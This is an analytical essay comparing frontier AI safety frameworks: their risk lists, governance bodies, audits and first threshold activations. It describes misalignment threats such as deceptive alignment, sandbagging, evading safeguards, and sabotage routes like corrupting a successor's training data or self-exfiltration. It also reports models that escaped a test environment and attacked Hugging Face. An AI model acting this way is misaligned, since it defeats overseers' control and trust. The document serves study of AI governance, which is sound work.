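A threshold covers only the danger it was written for, so a safety framework is limited by its list of dangers. People warning about AI in spring 2023 spoke of extinction, propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of control over civilisation. Most developers now list three or four dangers.

The table compares the lists in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). It also covers the frameworks that Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025, both among the twelve policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The last row covers China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document from the national cybersecurity standards committee and the national computer emergency team. It sorts risks into those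 inherent in the technology, those that arise from its applications, and those to society (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026).

| Framework | Mass-casualty weapons | Cyberattacks | AI that escapes control or speeds up its own development | Manipulation | Bias, jobs and other social harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological | No | Automated research; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | No | No |
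| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological under study | Yes | AI self-improvement; autonomy and evasion of safeguards under study | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | AI research and misalignment, as one domain | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | Advanced autonomy | No | No |
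| Amazon, February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | Automated AI research | No | No |
| China's official framework, September 2025 | Biological, chemical and nuclear | Yes | Loss of human control | Yes | Yes |

### Extreme harm, with people as the cause

Every row includes weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, so in this respect the companies kept the scale of harm that the warnings described. Anthropic defines "catastrophic risk" as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and it declines to adopt any statute's definition. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

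The companies' rules, like the warnings, also covered machines that did not exist yet. In March 2025, Anthropic set a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Eleven months later, in the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that its best model still could not help well-resourced groups make novel chemical or biological weapons. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, developers should define at least one risk tier for capabilities that no current model has.

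Yudkowsky warned of a machine that would kill everyone, whereas the weapons entries concern people who kill with a machine's advice. Anthropic's lower threshold covers a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The higher one concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Even with the best models of 2023, such a team would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can take that specialist's place in a project whose results could be as bad as COVID-19 or worse.

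Misuse was the easier danger to manage through rules, because a tester can put a weapons question to a model and have an expert mark the answer, and a company can respond to a bad result by blocking such questions. The national security explanation also fits the weapons and cyber entries. It fits the entries on automated research and misalignment less well, because no defence ministry had an established office for either.

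### How loss of control came back

Loss of control was always on the lists of dangers in some form, at first as autonomy. Anthropic and OpenAI covered autonomy in their 2023 documents, and Google DeepMind (2024) set thresholds for it alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Autonomy is a capability and implies nothing about motive, since a model that copies itself to a new computer may be doing so because a criminal told it to.

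Two of the three companies then downgraded even this, Anthropic with its checkpoint of October 2024 and OpenAI in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists autonomous replication among its "research categories", dangers that might be severe but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. The same group includes sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests) and undermining safeguards. A machine would need these abilities to escape control by stealth, so OpenAI had recognised that danger but set no threshold for it.

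OpenAI's framework kept one indirect protection against misalignment, a model's pursuit of ends its developers did not intend. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This makes some sense, since a model would have to be good at hacking to break out of a company's computers. But a model that was only modestly skilled at hacking and very good at deceiving its supervisors would not trigger the safeguards.

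Google DeepMind brought concern about a model's motives back into the rules in February 2025, when the second version of its framework dealt with deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model only appears to share its developers' aims (Google DeepMind 2025). Since April 2026 the company has also had an early-warning level for "stealth and situational awareness", the latter meaning a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test. A model reaches this level when the company cannot rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI researcher, calls this arguably the most important of the company's new early-warning levels, but criticizes its definition as vague because it doesn't indicate which tests would show that a model has reached it.

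Anthropic added "high-stakes sabotage" to its list in February 2026 and by July had renamed it "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". The category covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately capable of subterfuge. Anthropic fears that such a system could make a later global catastrophe much more likely. The February report gives the example of an increase of half or more, which would turn a 2 per cent chance into 3 per cent. It also describes eight ways this could happen. For example, a model might hold back its best work on safety research, plant a weakness in code for a later model to exploit, corrupt its successor's training data, or copy itself out of the company.

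This is Yudkowsky's fear in a form that a compliance department can handle. The danger is now a machine that behaves like a disloyal employee who tampers with the books, rather than one that kills everyone. Anthropic's remedies are those a bank would use, such as divided access, review of each other's work and constant monitoring. Staff can check for this kind of behavior today, which they could not do with the warning that "everyone on Earth will die." This version also places the catastrophe in the future, caused by some other system, and leaves the company to estimate how much its present models raise the odds.

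Misalignment has since grown in importance. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers it before any other threat and spends more than sixty pages on it. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low but not negligible" to "low". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's argument supported "very low", but the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

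The definition has meanwhile narrowed. In February Anthropic included "more innocent mistakes" that a model might make when the stakes were high. By August, Mowshowitz reports, it had excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code, although the policy still covers sabotage that a system commits "inadvertently". He objects that the recent failures at OpenAI, which led up to a model's hack of the company Hugging Face, mostly involved incidental harm. A model corrupted part of the training process while pursuing another goal, without aiming to damage anything. If he is right, Anthropic's most detailed analysis focuses on deliberate sabotage even though incidental harm is more likely.

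### Categories the companies removed

Until April 2025 OpenAI graded its models on persuasion. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), recent models had already risen to "medium" in this category when the company stopped assessing it. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not fit the criteria for severe harm. It said it would address the problem through the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

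A false belief usually spreads over weeks, and other people can argue against it, so persuasion does fit poorly with a test of immediate or irreversible harm. But a rigged election is hard to undo. After the change, no level of persuasive skill would hold up a release under the framework. OpenAI dropped the category as its models' ratings were rising, which fits the self-protection explanation, but the old rules still allowed release at "medium".

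Google DeepMind went the other way five months later. It added a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, according to *DeepMind expands Frontier Safety Framework with new AI risk domains*. The European Code had listed harmful manipulation among its four main risks in July 2025, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices align with the Code and with Californian law. OpenAI therefore has to answer in Europe to a code that includes a danger it removed from its own list. Two companies that sell similar products reached opposite conclusions about manipulation within half a year, which suggests that judgments of severity depend partly on who applies the criteria.

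Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its policy in February 2026, along with references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy and guessed that the company now thought these dangers unlikely to lead to catastrophe. An appendix to the February risk report lists criteria that may have influenced the decision. Anthropic gives priority to threats where AI clearly adds to the danger from other technology, and less to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. A nuclear bomb might fail the first test because the hard part is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply. This argument is reasonable, but outsiders have had to infer it.

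Cyberattacks are an odder case. Anthropic had never made them a formal category, only a capability under "active assessment", and its threat intelligence staff study them outside the policy. Mowshowitz accepts that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough on its own but thinks a company has to deal with the risk in practice. Bengio and colleagues found growing evidence that criminals and groups associated with states were using AI in real attacks. In a regulatory proposal on its website, Anthropic names offensive cyber operations as one of four risks that developers' legal duties should prioritise. Perhaps the company thinks a law for the whole industry needs a longer list than a policy for one developer, but its policy doesn't include that argument.

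### Harms that never got a threshold

No company in the table has a threshold for discrimination or unemployment. Anthropic still has staff who study child safety, political bias, self-harm and the encouragement of users' delusions, and others who track how AI affects jobs. It keeps these subjects out of its policy because it expects better safeguards from concentrating on a few risks than from spreading its effort over many. But nothing in the policy triggers action on a harm it leaves out, the periodic risk report doesn't have to cover that harm, and no executive has to approve the company's assessment of it. The company may care a great deal about such a harm, but that care depends on the priorities of whoever is in charge.

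The *International AI Safety Report* has become narrower too. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. For 2026, after consultation, Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the work of a new United Nations panel. They kept chapters on the labour market and human autonomy, which companies' thresholds leave out.

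The rules cover concentration of power only weakly. Anthropic counts rapid disruption of the global balance of power among the dangers of automated research, and in February it also mentioned the balance within nations. For models at the automated research threshold, it recommends controls that would stop even a company's own chief executive from getting round the rules on how staff may use AI. This comes close to Weber's question of who controls the bureaucracy. However, Anthropic lists the recommendation among measures for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. It does plan to log and analyse all critical AI development work, including the behaviour of human insiders.

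No threshold in the table covers the gradual loss of human influence. Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave the best-known account of it in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and consent, and that this need would fade as machines took over the work, even if no machine rebelled. Google DeepMind comes closest with its concern that automated research may reduce society's ability to manage AI risks, but its thresholds still measure what a model can do in the laboratory.

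The Chinese documents cover a much broader range of dangers. The first edition of the official framework, from September 2024, named discrimination, a widening gap between those with and without access to AI, and upheaval in employment, as well as machines that seek power for themselves. It has no capability thresholds of the kind the companies use. However, Zhang and colleagues report that a separate national standard from April 2025 covers 31 categories of risk, including discrimination and unfair commercial practices, and sets quantitative thresholds for evaluating models. Officials can therefore write a measurable rule about discrimination if they want one. Every list of dangers depends on what its writers think needs protection, and the same body of Chinese regulation requires providers to show that their models uphold core socialist values.

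### Whose idea of safety?

Several critics think the companies' lists are short because one community wrote them. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), trace AI safety to effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. They look at four places where the community's members form and spread their beliefs: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Members take jobs across companies, universities and policy organisations, and bring their moral convictions along with their technical claims.

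In the journal *Science* in 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, asked on whose terms AI would be safe. They argued that technical methods could not be enough, because harm also depends on the institutions that build and use a system. Bareis and colleagues add that speculation about the worst case hinders the regulation of existing harms, such as dependence on privately owned infrastructure and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. They use the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's phrase "radical foreshortening of the conditional" to describe how a writer begins with what would follow if a certain machine existed and, a few pages later, argues as though it did.

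Defenders of a separate regime for catastrophe reply that people normally make technology safe by trial and error. After a plane crash, for example, investigators study what happened and engineers change the design. Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that this cannot work for existential risks, since no one would be left to learn from the mistake. Anthropic uses a milder version of the argument, giving more weight to prevention where early warning and response are difficult. Defenders also argue that laws and courts already deal with present harms. A job applicant rejected by a biased program can sue for damages, but no court could adequately compensate for the harm of a pandemic.

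The critics are right about the origins of the form, at least at Anthropic, where people from the movement wrote the policy. Influence of this kind also reached governments. Bareis and colleagues point out that Bengio chaired one of the working groups for the European Code. The Chinese framework complicates the charge, though. A standards committee in Beijing also listed weapons and loss of control, and although Chinese scientists had signed joint statements with Western colleagues, effective altruism can hardly have dictated the result. Evidently, people outside the movement fear extreme harm too. The committee also listed social harms, which shows that a framework can cover extreme risks without leaving social harms out.

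Nordmann's objection has less force against a threshold than against an essay, because an if-then commitment treats the danger as hypothetical until a model shows the ability in question. Watching for that moment still takes money and staff now. Anthropic has tried to be more careful about treating AI as a person, a habit that Bareis and colleagues criticised. Mowshowitz reports that in August the company defined misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context, and no longer of a scheming machine. Yet the definition still uses terms for judging conduct, since a computation counts as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or otherwise objectionable.

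The defenders' argument from existing law is weaker than it seems. Making a biological weapon is already a crime almost everywhere, but companies still added their own safeguards because punishment after the event would come too late. Courts are a better remedy for discrimination, but only for people who discover it, and few rejected applicants ever see how the software ranked them. Courts can do little for people whose trade has disappeared.

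The argument from trial and error is stronger, and it justifies a longer list of dangers than the companies have. A small group that used AI to seize lasting power could not be voted out, and people who had slowly lost their influence over governments and markets might be unable to regain it. These harms are as irreversible as a pandemic, and they are close to what the signatories of the March 2023 open letter meant by losing control of civilisation. If irreversibility were the only criterion, the companies' frameworks would set thresholds for both.

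These dangers seem to be missing because one of OpenAI's five criteria is that a danger must be measurable. Testers can score a model's answers about a virus, but nobody has a test for how much say people will have in their own affairs in twenty years. The safety community's beliefs don't explain the omissions, since Kulveit and several of his co-authors belong to that community, and Mowshowitz, who writes for it, worries that a company with three chosen threat models will come to treat them as the only threats that matter. A wider choice of advisers might not change much. Nelson is now a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, and its 2026 edition still dropped bias and privacy.

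## Offices, reports and sign-off inside the companies

A list of dangers, even a complete one, protects people only if someone has the job of checking models against it and the power to act on the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have both created offices for this work, but Anthropic relies mainly on one officer and OpenAI on a committee.

### A release at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the company's own specialists assess the risks of its models. Their main document is the risk report, which covers every released model and the riskier internal ones and explains why the company thinks it should proceed. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, so new models will often come out between reports. If a new model is much more capable than any already released, the company must publish a separate analysis of it at release. For a model that only its own staff use, the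 company must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public.

The specialists who draft a risk report estimate how much danger remains from each threat after safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify that danger. They must also list any departures from the safeguards described in the last report. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks outside experts it trusts for comments.

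The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is good enough and what happens to the model. After deciding, they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. The board and the trustees have to approve the decision only if it relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already create. The policy does not specify who decides when this exception applies, but the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means.

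At Anthropic, one officer approves releases, checks large contracts against the company's safety policy, makes sure safety work has enough resources, proposes amendments to the policy, and receives complaints that someone has broken it. Banks usually separate the people who take risks from the people who challenge them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, could not tell which of these two roles Anthropic's officer has, and the officer's duties suggest both.

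An employee who thinks someone has broken the policy can report it, anonymously if they wish, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. A complaint about the officer can go to a member of the board, and the board gets a summary of all complaints every quarter. Anthropic also promises not to make current or former staff sign agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. But the reporting channel covers only breaches of the policy. An employee who thinks the company has followed its policy and is still about to release a dangerous model can only comment on the draft or speak out, and needs to see the evidence to do either well. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance could read the unredacted risk report. Anthropic now guarantees that access to at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with minimal redactions.

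Anthropic must commission an outside review only when it concludes that a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 the trust can also ask for a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a relative, partner or housemate who works there. In August Anthropic had not concluded that any model had crossed the threshold, so unless the trust had asked for a review, the company went beyond its own rules when it let METR read the private report. Williams and Freund had complained in the spring that such narrow triggers would leave Anthropic "grading its own homework".

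### OpenAI's committee and a disputed team

At OpenAI the central body is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Staff send it one report on what a model can do and another on the planned safeguards. The group judges which threshold the model has reached and how much risk the safeguards leave, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation and, as Stelling and colleagues point out, can also decide without the group's participation. The board's safety committee can call for documents and review the leadership's decision, and the board can reverse it.

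Weber thought that a single official decides faster and is clearly responsible for the result, while a committee weighs a matter more thoroughly but blurs responsibility. OpenAI's committee only advises, which keeps responsibility clear but also means the committee cannot stop a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the committee. Three years after its open letter called for a pause, the institute was grading companies and proposing changes to an internal committee's powers, so the people who gave the warnings had become more bureaucratic along with the companies.

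OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet European and Californian law. The framework requires the company to explain in writing why it accepts the risk that remains after safeguards, and to include foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. A later official could then see when to reopen the decision. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform this written explanation, as does advice from outside experts, though only "as available and appropriate".

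In August 2026 it became unclear who was doing the work the committee relied on. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subjects, such as biology and cyber, and the company regarded the change as streamlining before it went public. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. The timing drew attention because a few weeks earlier OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

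OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin's outlet admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

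The two sides agree that separate leaders are responsible for separate dangers, but disagree about whether they still form a team. Constantin wrote that no single team now saw the whole picture, and that a model could be moderately worrying in several areas without alarming the specialist in any one of them. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could still put the findings together, so someone may well still have that duty, but outsiders cannot check this from the published rules. In May OpenAI had named a "Head of Preparedness" among the officials who could propose changes to its governance framework, but the spokesperson's statement mentioned nobody with that title. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog within 30 days of any material change to that framework. The promise does not cover reorganisations of the staff who carry out the framework, and the public learned of this one from a newspaper.

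### Three days late

Anthropic's first policy required a round of tests at least every three months. In October 2024, after a year under that policy, Anthropic published a review of its compliance and reported that its latest tests had finished three days late. It said the delay had let staff get better at drawing out what the models could do. It then extended the interval to six months.

The review listed lapses besides the missing safety buffer. Staff had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without amending it, though an ambiguous passage may have required an amendment. Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step before it answers, or giving it several attempts and counting the best. Omitting these techniques matters more than the three days, because a model tested without them can look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic judged the risk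 minimal in every case, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track its compliance.

In 1940 the American sociologist Robert Merton described how following a rule can replace the purpose the rule served, which he called the displacement of goals. Bureaucracies need reliable officials, so they train and promote people to respect procedure, and some come to value procedure for its own sake. One of Merton's examples was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who had flown Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because he had not lived in the country continuously for five years. He had spent part of that time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition.

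Unlike the officials in Balchen's case, Anthropic's testers let a deadline pass because they thought better tests served its purpose. The company did find a milder form of Merton's problem, though. In its policy's changelog, Anthropic explains that the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. This is a good reason for a longer interval, but it does not show that six months was right. A three-day delay did not require doubling the interval, and models were improving quickly at the time. People who can rewrite the rules that bind them may be more likely to loosen those rules whenever they are inconvenient than to follow them for their own sake.

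In 2024 Anthropic could tell to the day whether it had kept to its timetable. By February 2026 the difficulty was deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold. When Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for automated research, it admitted that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 the same day, having promised at the previous model's launch to write one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The report was a sensible response, since a written argument lets critics see which parts rest on judgement, but it could not restore the certainty that a date or a test score had given.

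Goal displacement seems a greater danger with the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of improvements that Anthropic has set itself since February 2026. The company calls these goals ambitious but achievable, and not hard commitments. It wants them to push staff into safety work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities, and says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it cannot reach them. In April Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of the goals by launching some ambitious research projects on security and completing an internal report on how different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards. Both are activities, and neither in itself makes a model safer. Anthropic did replace the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for their progress, which is how a company would guard against the goal displacement Merton described. It is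 too early to tell whether that will work.

### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them, and governs the work. For example, they checked whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept and whether it has an executive in charge of risk. Scores ran from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary provision, and a commitment worded "we may consider" scored lower than one worded "we will". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, and two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

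The scores were low, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34 per cent for Anthropic. The table gives the overall scores, the governance scores and the scores for two offices that banks routinely have.

| Company | Overall (%) | Governance (%) | Executive risk officer (%) | Internal audit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 49 | 75 | 25 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
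| G42 | 24 | 38 | 25 | 25 |
| Meta | 21 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Amazon | 18 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 16 | 16 | 0 | 10 |
| NVIDIA | 16 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Magic | 11 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Naver | 10 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Cohere | 8 | 7 | 25 | 0 |
| Median | 18 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Best existing provisions combined | 54 | 75 | 75 | 50 |

The last row shows what a company would score if, for each criterion, it copied the best provision any of the twelve had already written. The gap between that score and the median is widest for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy risk officers, auditors and board committees from older industries but mostly haven't, and that nobody may yet know how to do some of the analysis. No company stated how likely a harm of a given severity would have to be before it became unacceptable,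 and none committed to a process for finding kinds of danger not already on its list.

The scores cover only some qualities of the written frameworks. A company could score well with a clearly defined threshold that is too high to catch anything. It could also do careful work that it leaves out of its framework. SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, to write its framework, which came third. The authors disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check it. They graded Anthropic's policy of May 2025, not the rewritten version of 2026. The ranking also depends on the method. Meta scored just above Google DeepMind, but two other assessments put Google DeepMind ahead because they also considered evidence such as published safety research.

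### Audits and ceremonies

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing had spread far beyond company accounts because it reassures people who cannot inspect something for themselves. Auditors usually check whether an organisation has a system for controlling its work rather than examining the work itself, and organisations learn to produce the evidence these checks require. Audits can then become a ritual that reassures people without showing whether a hospital treats patients well or a school teaches children to read.

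Anthropic commissions a third party each year to check whether it has followed its main procedures, and says the review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the right people received a risk report on time even if the report's conclusion was wrong. Stelling and colleagues' grading study has the same problem, because its criterion for how often companies test their models rewarded a complete rule. Anthropic got full marks for specifying both a time interval and an increase in computing effort. Naver, a South Korean company that promised tests every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance, scored 90 per cent, even though Anthropic's interval was by then six months.

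METR's reviews fit Power's theory less well. A ritual should reassure, but METR's review of the February risk report found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, and in the summer METR thought the company's models might already have crossed the threshold. METR examined the reasoning as well as the procedure. The table also suggests that Power's audit society has hardly reached most of these companies, since seven of the twelve did not mention internal audit.

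In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt the offices and procedures that society regards as rational, because these bring legitimacy and support whether or not they help with the work. They called such structures myth and ceremony. To keep the structures from getting in the way, managers separate them from what staff actually do and avoid inspecting the difference closely.

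Eight of the twelve companies scored nothing for having an office such as chief risk officer, although the title is easy to create and familiar to investors. If safety frameworks were mainly ceremony, companies should have copied recognisable offices like this one first. Instead they copied the framework document and its outline of a decision procedure, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent for their rules on whether to go ahead with a model. This fits Meyer and Rowan's account of ceremony if outsiders demanded a published framework, which the companies had promised at Seoul, rather than a well-staffed risk department.

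Some direct evidence shows a gap between structure and practice. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI, Elon Musk's company, released its model Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document, although it had committed to sharing its test results. They also found that companies outside the leading five had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. One possible reason is that a company with weaker models can make ambitious promises without expecting to act on them. A company can also have more structure than it discloses. Google DeepMind named three internal councils in one version of its framework and replaced them with an "appropriate governance function" in the next, but the councils may have continued to work as before.

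The theory is weakest at explaining Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, which the company adopted to protect against theft of its models and their use for weapons. Williams and Freund recount that Holden Karnofsky has stressed how much effort it took to develop these safeguards under the old policy. A purely ceremonial rule would have taken much less effort.

### Plans for events that have never happened

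In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied official plans for disasters of which the planners had little or no experience, including plans for surviving a nuclear war, evacuating Long Island after a reactor accident, and cleaning up a huge oil spill in Alaska. When the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the oil companies could not do what their plan had promised. Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents". Planners can write such plans without lying. They present an uncertainty that nobody can estimate as a manageable risk, often by likening it to something familiar, and the plan helps persuade the public that experts are in control.

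Anthropic's comparison of AI models with dangerous viruses made an unknown hazard look like one that laboratories had handled for decades. Safety frameworks are weakest where companies have the least experience. The median score in the grading study was 6 per cent for measures that would assure people that a model will not escape control, and most companies described research they hoped to do. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI conceded that its original framework, which it wrote largely in December 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. OpenAI attributed that ability to one of its own models in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026.

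Clarke's planners claimed a control that they did not have, whereas recent company documents claim rather little. Anthropic writes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for outside review of risk reports, and calls its own attempt an experiment. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aircraft. A plan that admits its limits is not a fantasy in Clarke's sense, and the older policies were more open to Clarke's charge partly because they promised more. Such a plan can still be useless in an emergency, and when a company promises only to develop safeguards, outsiders have nothing definite to hold it to.

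### What files let outsiders see

These four theories explain how rules can fail, but they don't show that people would be safer without rules. The alternative in 2023 was to take the word of the people in charge. When a chief executive says only that the company tests its models carefully, there is no deadline to check the company against. Anthropic's three-day delay became visible because the company had written down an interval, kept records and compared the two. Readers could then see that it had doubled the interval and decide whether the reason was good enough.

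Outsiders have found other changes just by comparing texts. Stelling and colleagues noticed that xAI changed "would" to "may" between the February 2025 draft of its framework and the final version that August, and that it dropped a commitment to let outside testers try to break its safeguards. The final version also left out the draft's specific capability thresholds. By then xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on tests of cyber ability. The comparison does not show why xAI made the changes, but it gives journalists, investors and regulators a precise question to ask.

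However, the same companies decide what goes into the files, so the files won't show a breach that nobody recorded. Anthropic reviewed itself in 2024. The Preparedness dispute shows how little readers can learn from a published framework about the people behind it. Because of such gaps, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argued in September 2026 for giving independent assessors much the same access as employees, including to internal systems, staff and documents. It recommends that assessors work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and have a clear way to escalate problems. It proposes starting with how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the company's models are aligned.

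Embedded assessment would directly test Meyer and Rowan's theory, since an assessor who can talk to engineers can find out whether the formal procedure describes their work. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was starting with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. It also set out protocols for settling disputes, talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing the results. Embedded assessors can share the inside knowledge that Weber saw as a source of officials' power, but only while the company lets them stay.

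## What happened when models reached the thresholds

For their first twenty months, safety frameworks required no expensive safeguards, because no model came close enough to a threshold. In May 2025 one did, and over the next sixteen months Anthropic and OpenAI applied their most important rules for the first time. These rules affected how the companies released a model in 2025, and in 2026 OpenAI's model Astra came under a clause that called for work to stop.

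### Two precautions in 2025

Under the policy then in force, Anthropic had to apply its ASL-3 safeguards to any model that reached the lower of its two weapons thresholds, which still covered radiological and nuclear weapons. If its staff could not show that a model fell short of the threshold, they had to treat the model as having reached it.

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic could not show to be below the threshold requiring its ASL-3 safeguards. In one small trial, volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who had Opus 4's help scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but on 22 May 2025 it released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards, which it called a "precautionary and provisional" step.

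The safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that check questions and answers as they appear and block those about weapons. Anthropic also put in place more than a hundred security measures, such as requiring two people to approve access, to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company announced no delay to the launch, though an early research version of the classifiers had increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24 per cent.

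"Precautionary" makes the decision sound more voluntary than it was. The rule bound Anthropic in the sense that an executive who wanted to launch without the safeguards would have had to break the policy or claim proof that the staff did not have. But the company had edited the rule eight days earlier, so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle the weights. There was a case for the change, since theft by such employees is among the hardest to prevent. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, drew attention to its timing. Because of the edit, the activation does not show whether Anthropic could have met the standard as it stood at the start of May.

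OpenAI faced a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer. Under the framework it had adopted in April, a model reached "High" in biology if it gave novices meaningfully more help towards a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. A High model needed strong security, and it needed safeguards against misuse before release. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent met the definition but chose to treat it as High. It had described its preparations in June, and it launched the agent with training to refuse dangerous requests, constant automated monitoring and a process for banning users.

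OpenAI had more discretion than Anthropic. Its framework did not require staff to assume the worst when tests were inconclusive. They were to reach a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. Leaders who preferred to wait for proof could have cited the framework to defend that choice.

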